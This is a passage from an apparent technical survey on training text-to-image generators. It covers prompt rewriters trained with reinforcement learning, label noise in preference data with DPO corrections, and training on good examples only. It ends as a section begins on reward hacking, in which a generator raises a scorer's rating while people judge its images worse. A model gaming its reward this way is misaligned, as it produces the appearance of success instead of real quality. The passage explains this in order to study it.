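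The same rewriter also helped generators it had not trained with. It raised the overall score of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.69 to 0.75 and that of PixArt-Σ, a smaller generator, from 0.54 to 0.62. T2I-CompBench is a better test of unfamiliar requests because the training prompts did not copy its form. On this benchmark, FLUX's score for spatial relations rose from 0.25 to 0.33 and its colour score from 0.72 to 0.75, while its texture score did not change.

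### Rewrites that drift from the request

A rewriter has to add details the user left out, and it can lose or change details the user gave in the process. *APE* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) includes a request that defines a bus without using the word, as a large vehicle that carries the public on a fixed route for a fare. An untrained rewriter turned this into "a large, modern sedan" with a driver in a tailored suit. After reinforcement learning, the rewriter kept the definition and added scenery around it, though it still did not write "bus".

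Huang and colleagues train small rewriters for frozen generators and score each image against the user's original request. In one experiment, the reward combined PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1. The table shows results for the generator Z-Image-turbo on DrawBench, a set of varied test prompts. ImageReward was not part of the training reward.

| Rewriter | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
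|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.05 | 0.283 | 0.300 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 22.23 | 0.252 | 0.280 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained | 23.18 | 0.281 | 0.313 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 22.91 | 0.272 | 0.302 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 23.05 | 0.277 | 0.305 | 1.04 |

Training reversed most of the harm that the untrained rewriters caused. However, CLIPScore remained slightly lower than with no rewriter, even though it was part of the reward. This can happen with a combined reward because a gain in visual appeal can offset a small loss in how well the image matches the request.

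For complicated requests, Huang and colleagues split prompt rewriting into several steps. A router chooses which of ten aspects of the picture, such as lighting or composition, need more detail. Separate rewriters describe those aspects, and a composer combines the descriptions into one prompt. Huang and colleagues first trained the models on 10,000 examples written by Gemini-3.1-Pro, then used 30 steps of reinforcement learning.

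With Qwen3-4B as the rewriter and Z-Image-turbo as the generator, the score on the short prompts of UniGenBench, a test of prompt-following, was 0.693 without rewriting. It rose to 0.722 with an untrained single-step rewriter, 0.772 when the task was divided, 0.823 after supervised fine-tuning to copy a stronger model, and 0.836 after reinforcement learning from image scores. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed only about a tenth of the gain over the untrained single-step rewriter, and dividing the task and fine-tuning contributed the rest.

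Long prompts already contain many details, so a rewriter has less to add and can lose more of what the user asked for. The same trained system lowered FLUX.2-klein-9B's score on long prompts from 0.879 to 0.864, although it raised the scores of the other three generators. The system also drifted from the request in one of the paper's showcase examples, where the user asked for a Shiba Inu with a square watermelon body and the system's prompt turned the dog's head into a slice of watermelon too.

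### Scoring against the original or the rewritten prompt

The prompt used to score images affects what the rewriter learns. Suppose a user asks for "four dogs on a beach", and a judge scores each image by the share of requirements it meets. The original request has three requirements: dogs, exactly four of them, and a beach.

| Rewritten prompt | Image | Score against the original | Score against the rewrite |
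|---|---|---|---|
| "a pack of dogs on a beach" | three dogs on a beach | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "four dogs in a row on a beach, the last one spotted" | four plain dogs in a row on a beach | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The second image is what the user wanted, but it loses if the judge scores the images against the rewritten prompts. Training on those scores would teach the rewriter to write vague prompts that are easy to satisfy. Scoring against the original request avoids this, but it does not penalize unwanted additions, such as a lighthouse on the beach. A scorer that measures general appeal might even reward them.

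The best training signal for the rewriter may not be the best one for the generator. In the first row, the generator followed its prompt exactly, but the rewriter had removed the number. If both models train on the score of 0.67, the generator learns to produce images that match "a pack of dogs" less well. One remedy would be to score the rewriter against the original request and the generator against the prompt it received, which would require a second evaluation for each image.

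### Parrot and Pareto selection

In *Parrot*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a prompt expander and a generator together on several rewards. Weighting the rewards by hand can improve some measures at the expense of others, so they instead trained only on the images kept by Pareto selection, which drops an image only if another in the same batch is better on every reward.

This filter discards fewer images as the number of rewards grows. With eight images and independent rewards, it keeps an average of 2.7 images for two rewards and 5.8 for four. It keeps an image that ranks first on one reward even if that image ranks last on all the others, unless another image ties with it for first. Real rewards usually agree to some extent, and the filter then removes more images.

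At inference, Parrot limits drift by guiding the image toward both the original and the expanded prompt. This can restore a detail that the expander dropped, but it does not stop the expander from learning to drop it. In experiments and a user study, Lee and colleagues found that Parrot improved on several baselines in aesthetics, human preference, sentiment and fit to the prompt.

Later work keeps Pareto selection but questions parts of the method. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that Parrot and similar methods often need extra modules or relabelled image pairs, and that they do not examine why reward hacking happens. *POCA* (2026), which covers rendering text in images, sorts samples into Pareto sets to remove ambiguous training signals and reports more stable training with several rewards.

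### PromptRL, step by step

*PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for training a rewriter alongside the generator. The first is that good generators produce very similar images from the same prompt, which gives GRPO little to learn from. On a CLIP similarity scale where identical images score 1, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored between 0.58 and 0.72, and those from FLUX.1-dev scored 0.92 or 0.93. Rewording the prompt lowered FLUX's similarity to about 0.85.

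The second reason is that a generator can become too dependent on the wording of its training prompts. A generator trained with Flow-GRPO scored 0.92 on GenEval with the original prompts but 0.81 after a language model reworded them. The same rewording raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3, which had no such training, from 0.58 to 0.63, so bad rewrites are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

PromptRL uses FLUX.1-dev as the generator and Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the rewriter. One round of training goes as follows:

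1. Take a training prompt $p_0$ and generate two images from it without changing the wording.
2. Have the rewriter produce six new versions of the prompt, and generate one image from each. All eight images start from different random noise.
3. Score each image $x_i$, using a reward such as a GenEval check. Add a format reward, which requires the rewriter to put its new prompt between the right tags.
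4. Turn the eight scores into advantages $A_i$ with the usual GRPO formula, treating all eight images as one group.
5. Update the rewriter using the six rewritten prompts, and update the generator using all eight images.

If the first two samples are the ones with the original wording, the two updates follow these gradients:

$$\nabla J_{\mathrm{rewriter}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=3}^{8} A_i\,\nabla\log \pi(p_i\mid p_0)\right]$$

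$$\nabla J_{\mathrm{generator}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x_i\mid p_i)\right]$$

$\pi(p_i \mid p_0)$ is the rewriter's probability of producing prompt $p_i$ from the original, and $p_\theta(x_i \mid p_i)$ is the generator's probability of producing the image by the denoising steps it took. The two models share the advantages, but each gradient updates only its own model's weights, and no gradient passes between the models.

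Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, the format is always right, and six of the eight images are correct. One of the wrong images came from the original wording and the other from a rewrite. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct image has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Training then makes the rewriter more likely to produce five of its prompts and less likely to produce one. It also makes the generator more likely to take the denoising steps that led to the six correct images and less likely to take those that led to the two wrong ones.

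The two images from the original prompt are a baseline that the rewrites should improve on. They also keep the generator trained on prompts as users write them, in case it is later used without the rewriter.

The formula scores each image against the prompt that produced it, which could reward vague rewrites. This risk probably matters little for GenEval and lettering, where the required objects or words can come from the training example. It is greater with a general scorer such as PickScore, whose score depends on the prompt it is given.

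### Results and sample efficiency

The table compares PromptRL with training the generator alone. Each column comes from a separate training run, with the reward matched to the test.

| Training | GenEval | Lettering accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.89 | 23.33 |
| Generator alone, with twice as many images | 0.93 | 0.93 | 23.85 |
| PromptRL, original prompts at inference | 0.94 | 0.97 | 24.01 |
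| PromptRL, rewritten prompts at inference | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |

The second row is the best comparison, because Wang and colleagues trained that model to test whether more images could replace the rewriter. PromptRL keeps most of its lead on lettering and PickScore with the rewriter switched off, so joint training seems to have improved the generator itself. On GenEval, the generator alone scored only 0.01 above that baseline, and rewriting prompts at inference added another 0.03.

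PromptRL reached Flow-GRPO's final GenEval score with about half as many generated images. That comparison leaves out the computation needed to run and train PromptRL's language model, which has 3 billion parameters. The GenEval run used about 200,000 images on eight H100 GPUs.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one model on all three rewards. They tagged each prompt with a single reward and normalized the scores separately for each tag, which avoids hand-set weights and Pareto selection. The model scored 0.93 on GenEval, 0.96 on lettering and 23.94 on PickScore, slightly below the three specialized models. But each image was scored on only one reward, so the generator was not directly trained to combine correct lettering with good looks.

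Rewriting also helped with image editing, but only after joint training. The EditReward score, which rates edited images, fell from 1.19 to 1.01 for the editor FLUX.1-Kontext when an untrained model rewrote its instructions. PromptRL raised the score to 1.43 with rewriting at inference and to 1.36 without it.

A rewriter trained with one generator can also improve another's results, but less than a rewriter trained for that generator. PromptRL's rewriter raised Stable Diffusion 3's GenEval score from 0.58 to 0.77, while one trained for that model raised it to 0.83. The generator, by contrast, can do worse with a different rewriter than with none. When Wang and colleagues replaced the trained rewriter with Qwen-3, the system's GenEval score dropped from 0.97 to 0.88, below the 0.94 it achieved with no rewriter.

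### Whether the wording or the generator earned the score

A single score for each image does not show whether the prompt rewriter or the generator was responsible for the result. Noise in generation can make the image from a clear prompt worse than the image from a poor one. Suppose one wording produces a correct image 80% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. With one image from each, the better wording wins 32% of comparisons, the worse one wins 12%, and 56% are ties. These errors average out over many groups, but the noise increases the number of images needed for training.

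This problem exists even with a frozen generator. Training both models adds another, because the generator's images come from different prompts. An image that is typical of the generator's output for a clear prompt can receive a positive advantage because it beats images from less clear prompts. The generator then learns from a difference that the rewriter created.

An experiment on the number of unchanged prompts suggests that this can do real damage. Wang and colleagues varied how many of the eight images came from the original wording, and tested the generator without a rewriter:

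| Images from the original wording | GenEval, overall | GenEval, positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Including one original prompt was worse than including none. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the rewriter soon finds better wordings, so the one image from the original prompt nearly always has a negative advantage. The generator then mostly learns what to avoid when given the original prompt.

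They attribute the recovery with two images to competition between the originals. This explanation seems incomplete because the formula compares each image with the whole group of eight, so two weak originals could both have negative advantages. Repeated training runs would show how much of the increase from 0.77 to 0.94 is due to chance.

Generating several images from each rewrite would more directly separate the rewriter's effect on the score from the generator's. The average score of a rewrite's images would measure the effect of its wording, and the differences among their scores would measure the generator's effect. With six rewrites and four images each, this would require 24 images, while PromptRL requires six.

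### Training the text encoder

Developers can also improve how a generator encodes prompts without changing the prompts. *TextCraftor* (2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's text encoder with the gradient of an image reward, much as ReFL does for the denoising network. Using this gradient avoids having to estimate a wording's effect from random samples.

TextCraftor leaves the words of the prompt unchanged, but the encoder's interpretation of them can still drift, and training on rewards alone can make it collapse. TextCraftor therefore adds a constraint based on CLIP. Fine-tuning the denoising network as well improves the results further. In the same experiments, automatic prompt expansion lowered the scores for how well images matched their prompts. Huang and colleagues later found the same pattern with untrained rewriters.

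### Training text and image steps in one model

Some systems combine the language model and the image generator. In *UniRL-Zero* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reasons about the request and writes an improved prompt, and a diffusion model generates the image using the language model's features. Every token and every denoising step receives the same advantage, based on the reward for the whole attempt. Unlike PromptRL, this system trains both parts and the connection between them end to end.

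The base model scored 0.69 on GenEval. Reinforcement learning on image generation alone raised this to 0.80, and training the written reasoning as well raised it to 0.85. Most of the additional gain came from the position score, which rose from 0.35 to 0.50. However, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on images paired with longer, reasoned prompts before the second version's reinforcement learning, so some of the difference may come from that stage.

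Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Aha Moments via Reinforcement Learning*, use a single model that produces both text and images as tokens. Their system, Janus-Pro-R1, draws an image, judges whether it matches the prompt, and draws another if the answer is no. It first learns these skills from examples. During reinforcement learning, a separate vision-language model gives each image a score $q_i$ between 0 and 1, and the system earns one reward for its images and another for its judgements:

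$$R_{\mathrm{gen}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} q_i + (T-K+1)\,q_K \qquad R_{\mathrm{comp}} = \frac{T}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(1-|q_i-e_i|\big)$$

$T$ is the maximum number of rounds, $K$ is the number used, and $e_i$ is the system's own verdict on image $i$, either 0 or 1. Suppose three rounds are allowed and the first image scores 0.3. The system correctly rejects it, then generates a second image that scores 0.9 and accepts it. The generation reward is 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.1, and the judgement reward is 1.5 × (0.7 + 0.9) = 2.4, for a total of 4.5. If the system had accepted the first image, each reward would have been 0.9, for a total of 1.8.

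The two rewards show whether an attempt failed because of the drawing or the judgement. But Pan and colleagues add them before calculating the advantage, then assign that one value to every text and image token in the attempt. If the system draws a poor image and correctly rejects it, the image's low reward still reduces the advantage assigned to the correct verdict.

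## Wrong and inconsistent preference labels

Every comparison loss described so far treats its label as correct, but labels can mislead for several reasons:

| Source | Example | Result of asking more people |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | someone clicks the wrong image | other raters outvote the mistake |
| Honest disagreement | six people in ten prefer a painted look, and four prefer a photographic one | the split stays near 60 to 40 |
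| Conflicting qualities | one image has the right objects, and the other has better texture | the split depends on which quality people care about more |
| Random error by a model judge | a vision-language model miscounts a crowd | human labels expose the error |
| Edited caption that still fits | "a cottage" becomes "an old cottage", and the cottage is old | people call it a tie |

A dataset with one label per pair can't separate these cases. Honest disagreement isn't an error under the Bradley-Terry model. If 60% of people prefer A, then A's score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than B's. DPO would settle at that margin if it were trained on many people's labels for the pair, but a single label shows only which image won.

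*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) treats labelling errors as one kind of minority preference in crowd-sourced data, and tries to identify which labels agree with the general public. Correcting the labels that disagree makes sense when an annotator misclicked, but if four in ten people really prefer the photographic look, the same correction removes their taste from the training data.

### How often people disagree

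Two ImageReward annotators agreed on 65.3% of comparisons. If every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.653$$

This gives an error rate of about 22%, which is the lowest average rate consistent with the agreement figure. If errors concentrate on difficult pairs, annotators agree more on the others, so a higher average error rate can produce the same overall agreement. For example, annotators would also agree 65.3% of the time if they always chose correctly on 31% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. The average error rate would then be about 35%, although many of the pairs they guessed on may have no right answer.

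Some annotators do report ties. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, removed the tied pairs, about 12% of Pick-a-Pic v2, and scored the rest with PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, ImageReward and an aesthetic classifier. All five agreed with the human label on 176,999 of these pairs, or 21%.

The other 79% of pairs are not all mislabelled. Even if every human label were correct, five scorers that each chose correctly 65% of the time, with independent errors, would all be right on only 12% of pairs. The 21% measures agreement among imperfect scorers, so it is weak evidence of how often people disagree.

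For edited captions there is less to go on, because neither Xian and colleagues nor the BiDPO paper reports an error rate.

### Training on flipped labels

The simplest model of label noise assumes that a share $e$ of the labels has been reversed at random. Write $z$ for the input to the logistic function, which is the margin times its multiplier, and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ for the DPO loss on one pair. The strength of the update is

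$$1-\sigma(z)$$

This weight never reaches zero, so DPO keeps raising the margin on every pair, including the wrong ones. The wrong pairs also get the largest updates. Suppose the generator has learned to favour better images with $z = 3$. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.05. If the label is reversed, $z$ is −3 and the weight is 0.95, so one wrong pair offsets about twenty correct ones.

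A smoothed loss, known as conservative DPO or cDPO, gives some weight to the possibility that the label is wrong:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{smooth}}(z) = (1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z)$$

Its update has a strength of $1-\sigma(z)-e$, which is zero when $\sigma(z) = 1-e$. The optimum is therefore

$$z^* = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

For $e = 0.2$ this is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the margin goes past that point, the update pulls it back.

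Smoothing limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't correct it, because the margin on a wrong pair also moves toward 1.39 in the wrong direction. It also weakens the correct signal. If the generator treats similar pairs alike, the 20% of wrong labels among them already hold plain DPO's margin to 1.39. Smoothing then applies the same discount again. The better image receives a total weight of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the optimum drops to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) points out this bias and proposes a loss that avoids it, called robust DPO or rDPO:

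$$\ell_{\mathrm{robust}}(z) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(z) - e\,\ell(-z)}{1-2e}$$

To see why it works, let $z$ be the margin in the correct direction. The label is correct with probability $1-e$ and reversed with probability $e$, so the average loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)\ell(z)-e\,\ell(-z)\big]+e\big[(1-e)\ell(-z)-e\,\ell(z)\big]}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2-e^2}{1-2e}\,\ell(z) = \ell(z)$$

The terms in $\ell(-z)$ cancel, and what remains is the loss on clean labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) compares the update strengths of these losses. Where smoothing subtracts $e$, the unbiased loss adds $e/(1-2e)$. With $e = 0.2$, they are:

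| $z$ | Plain DPO | Smoothed | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

The unbiased loss makes larger updates on every pair, whether or not its label is right. The mislabeled pairs have to cancel the excess from the correctly labeled ones, and this cancellation becomes fragile as $e$ approaches one half. The next table shows the weights on the given label and its reverse, and the size of an update at zero margin.

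| Flip rate $e$ | Weight on the given label | Weight on the reverse | Size of each update | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 25 | 0.5 |

At a flip rate of 0.49, every update has a size of 25, with 51% in the correct direction and 49% in the wrong one. The average is still 0.5, but any one batch is mostly noise. At a flip rate of exactly 0.5, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rates between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation. The 22% implied by the ImageReward annotators is slightly above that range.

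Another weakness of the unbiased loss is that it has no lower limit on a single pair, because its update never falls below $e/(1-2e)$. An image generator that memorizes its training pairs can therefore keep lowering the loss by denoising the rejected images worse and worse. Plain DPO also rewards this, but its updates shrink as the margin grows.

### When the flip rate varies

Neither correction identifies which labels are wrong. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested both on a language model by reversing up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Both corrections slowed the decline compared with plain DPO, but performance still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates. The paper's own method performed best at every flip rate. It reduces the parts of an update that conflict with the current margins and limits the influence of extreme examples.

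Real errors are also unlikely to be evenly spread. People make more mistakes on close pairs, and some annotators are less careful than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* therefore lets the flip probability depend on the example. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how reliable each annotator is, so that training doesn't treat a disputed pair like a unanimous one. Errors can favour one answer over the other, but according to *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, training can handle them as if they were symmetric. All three papers concern language models.

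Unlike most of these methods, *PLC-DPO* (2026) distinguishes uninformative pairs from correct and reversed ones. Training should not favour either item in an uninformative pair, so reversing its label is no better than keeping it.

*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) sets the label's certainty separately for each image pair. It scores both images with PickScore, normalizes the scores and converts them into two weights that add up to one. If the normalized scores differ by 0.4, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. In the smoothed loss above, that would place the optimum at $z = 0.4$, so a close pair would need only a small margin. The weights depend on the difference in PickScore, which may not match the share of people who would prefer each image.

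In *α-DPO*, Li, Yang and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to noise to the loss. They show that DPO's objective is equivalent to minimizing a forward KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything in the data, so training pushes the model to fit every label, including the wrong ones. They replace it with an α-divergence, a family of measures that can favour the most common preferences and limit the effect of outliers, and adjust $\alpha$ during training. They report better results than existing methods on synthetic and real datasets. A loss that favours common preferences should be robust to careless clicks, but it may also neglect less common tastes.

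### One label for several qualities

Liu and colleagues argue that much of the noise in image preferences comes from asking for one overall choice. In their example, the prompt describes a cow and her calf grazing under two white clouds. One image may follow the prompt better while the other has finer texture. Diffusion-DPO then trains the generator toward every feature of the chosen image, including its flaws.

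They show that this makes training less consistent. For a quality $k$, such as composition, let $p_a$ be the share of pairs in which the preferred image is also better on $k$, and $p_c$ the share in which it is worse. Let $m_a$ and $m_c$ be the average sizes of the helpful and harmful updates in those two groups. The variance of the effect on $k$ is then at least

$$p_a\,p_c\,(m_a+m_c)^2$$

If all updates have size 1 and 30% of the pairs conflict, the bound is 0.3 × 0.7 × 4 = 0.84. With 10% in conflict, it is 0.36. Training can still improve composition when the variance is high. At 30%, the average effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the right direction. A person who accepts weaker texture to get the right number of clouds hasn't made a mistake, and only pairs like this show how people trade one quality against another.

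One way to avoid such conflicts is to generate images until one is better on every quality. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) notes that this is common for diffusion models but objects that it leaves the conflict in the DPO loss unresolved.

Liu and colleagues' method, Semi-DPO, begins with the pairs on which all five scorers agreed with the human label. It treats the rest as unlabelled:

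1. Train the generator with Diffusion-DPO on 173,007 of the agreed pairs, and keep 3,992 for testing.
2. Use the trained generator to judge the remaining pairs. At each timestep, a positive margin keeps the original label and a negative margin swaps it.
3. Discard judgements with small margins, using a separate threshold for each range of timesteps.
4. Train again on the agreed pairs and the new labels, then repeat the cycle once.

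The labels depend on the timestep. The early, noisier steps largely determine composition and the later ones determine detail, so the same pair can be labeled in favor of image A at the noisier steps and image B at the later ones.

The table shows results on the HPSv2 prompts and on GenEval. MPS, a preference scorer that covers several qualities, was not among the five scorers used for filtering.

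| Model | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.139 | 20.86 | 12.21 | 42.3 |
| with Diffusion-DPO | 0.339 | 21.31 | 12.74 | 43.0 |
| with Diffusion-KTO | 0.690 | 21.45 | 13.02 | 43.7 |
| with Semi-DPO, agreed pairs only | 0.569 | 21.49 | 13.04 | not reported |
| with Semi-DPO, complete | 0.816 | 21.95 | 13.51 | 47.3 |
| SDXL | 0.839 | 22.61 | 14.47 | 55.6 |
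| with Diffusion-DPO | 1.070 | 22.95 | 14.83 | 58.0 |
| with Semi-DPO, complete | 1.095 | 22.82 | 15.00 | 58.4 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on a fifth of the pairs did better than the published Diffusion-DPO model. Relabelling the rest then raised MPS by somewhat more than that first gain over Diffusion-DPO. The advantage nearly disappeared on SDXL, where Diffusion-DPO scored higher on several tests, including MPS on PartiPrompts (11.79 against 11.63) and the T2I-CompBench++ tests of colour, shape and texture.

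Semi-DPO needs no new human labels, but its filter passes the preferences of five scorers on to the generator. When Liu and colleagues added ImageReward to a group of three scorers, the trained generator's ImageReward score rose from 0.459 to 0.524, while its MPS score rose only from 12.93 to 13.02. Some of the gains in the table are therefore on scorers that were also used to choose the data.

### Filtering pairs and correcting cheap labels

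*Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) discards even more data. Its method, FiFA, looks for a small set of pairs that together do well on three criteria. The first is the preference margin, since a pair with a clear winner is less likely to be mislabelled. The second is prompt quality, which a language model rates partly to exclude harmful content. The third is variety, estimated from the distances between each prompt and its nearest neighbours. Without this criterion, the filter could fill the set with near-copies of the easiest prompts.

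FiFA used less than 0.5% of the pairs and about 1% of the GPU time needed for the full data, and people preferred its images 17% more. This suggests that most pairs in these datasets add little. But choosing pairs by margin removes difficult comparisons along with wrong ones, and a generator may need some of the difficult ones to learn fine distinctions.

A small set of careful labels can also correct for errors in a larger, less reliable set. *DeDPO* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a few pairs labelled by people and many labelled by an AI system. It uses the human labels to remove the bias from the AI labels, whose errors would dominate if the two sets were simply mixed.

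A standard way to correct the average loss under AI labels is to add the difference between the human-label loss and the AI-label loss on the pairs that have both. Suppose the average loss under AI labels is 0.60 on the full data. On the pairs that people also labelled, it is 0.58 under AI labels and 0.65 under human labels. The corrected loss is 0.60 + (0.65 − 0.58) = 0.67. Unlike the unbiased loss for random flips, this correction doesn't require a known error rate, and it can correct errors that all point in the same direction. The small number of human-labelled pairs limits its precision.

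### Graded scores for a group of images

A binary label hides how large the difference was. Diffusion LAIR, the method that Wang and colleagues propose in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, instead trains on scores for all $N$ images made from a prompt. It turns each score $r_i$ into a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)} - \frac{1}{N}$$

The weights add up to zero, with positive values for the better images. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the best image dominates. With $s_i$ as the implicit reward of image $i$, the loss is the average over prompts, timesteps and noise of

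$$-\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

The first part raises the implicit reward of images with positive weights and lowers that of the others. The second penalizes large changes in either direction, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a finite target for every image:

$$s_i^* = \frac{N}{2\lambda}\,w_i$$

Suppose four images score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 1. Their weights are 0.28, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.18. If the scores are instead 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the weights of the best and worst images shrink to 0.026 and −0.024. The best image's weight is about eleven times smaller than in the first group, so a small random error in a close comparison does little harm. Ordinary DPO would treat the best image as the winner and the worst as the loser in both groups, regardless of the gap between their scores.

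The penalty also addresses an older weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while the generator gets worse at both images. With the penalty, that decline would raise the loss, because the targets add up to zero. Wang and colleagues report better results than strong preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. However, the scores come from a reward model, and in graded training the generator learns that model's consistent errors as readily as its correct judgements.

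### Learning from good examples only

If both images in a pair are poor, even a correct label says little about what a good image would look like. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, collect only good images and let the generator supply the contrast. Their loss, Diffusion-DRO, is in its basic form

$$\|\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\bar x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\mathrm{old}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

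where $\bar x_t$ is a noisy version of a good image, $\bar\epsilon$ is the noise added to it, and $x_t$ is a partly denoised image from a recent copy of the generator. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The second moves the predictions away from those of the recent copy, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{old}}$, which training replaces at regular intervals. A threshold stops the update once the good image is far enough ahead.

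The method avoids comparison errors because nobody has to choose between two images. Using the generator's own images also avoids a problem that Wu and colleagues see in Diffusion-KTO, where a set of bad examples with too many cats could teach the generator to avoid cats. When scored with PickScore, the method's images won more than 70% of comparisons with images from leading models. The result still depends on someone's choice of good images, and the second term moves the generator away from its own output even when that output is already good.

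Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, use professional photographs from HPDv3 as their good examples. They keep the more colourful ones, find the most noticeable region in each with a detection model, and redraw that region with an old Stable Diffusion model. In each training pair, the original photograph is the winner and the altered copy is the loser. They train first with Diffusion-DRO on the photographs and then with Diffusion-DPO on the pairs.

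| Model and training data | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Image quality (DeQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| 512 photograph pairs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Same method, popular AI images from Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
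| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| 512 photograph pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

In a study with 18 participants, people also preferred the trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the baselines. The large gain on HPSv3 warrants some caution, because that scorer was trained on the dataset the photographs came from.

Photographs don't seem to be essential. Images from Civitai, a site where people share AI-generated pictures, gave better results than photographs on all six of the paper's measures. Careful selection probably matters more than whether the images are photographs. That selection still involves human judgement, through the popularity of the Civitai images and through PickScore, which picked the 512 best photographs.

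Most of the gain came from the first stage. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the good images alone raised HPSv3 to 6.83, while the pairs alone raised it only to 6.11. The method Chen and colleagues used to produce the losers also made little difference. HPSv3 was 7.09 when they generated new images from the photographs' captions instead of redrawing one region.

### Which remedies suit caption pairs

The most likely error in a caption pair is an edited caption that still describes the image. Both captions are then correct, so the pair is a tie, and swapping the label would teach the generator to reject the original caption. The correct label is reversed only if the original caption is wrong, for example if a picture of five trees has the caption "three trees" and the edit changes it to "five trees".

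The unbiased loss is a poor fit for these errors. Its extra pushes cancel only if labels are wrong in both directions, but the original caption is always labeled as the preferred one. Every tie would therefore push the generator harder toward rejecting a true caption.

Smoothing carries over more easily, and its strength can depend on the type of edit. Suppose 10% of attribute edits and 40% of spatial edits still fit their images. Each caption should win half the time on a tie, so the smoothing rates would be half of those rates, 0.05 and 0.20, and the optimal values of $z$ would be 2.94 and 1.39. These percentages are invented, but checking a few hundred captions of each type would give real estimates. Spatial edits are a good place to start, since TKTO did slightly better without them.

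Filtering also works if the filter can judge how well a caption matches the image. Semi-DPO's five scorers would be unsuitable. The aesthetic classifier scores only the image, so it would give both captions the same score and the five could never agree. The other four did little better than guessing on Su and colleagues' test of positions, so they would keep or discard spatial edits almost at random. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well on that test and would be a much better filter.

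Letting the generator relabel its own caption pairs is riskier. If it has learned to detect the language model's wording, it will keep labeling every edited caption as false, with high confidence. A graded loss avoids this if a separate vision-language model scores several captions for each image. Two captions that fit the image equally well would then get equal targets, so the loss would not train the generator to reject either one.

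## How generators exploit cheap scores

A scorer's consistent errors don't cancel out over many examples the way random labelling errors partly do. If a scorer slightly overrates every picture with strong colours, the generator can raise its score by making every picture more colourful. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises while people judge the images to be worse.

### Why more scores don't help

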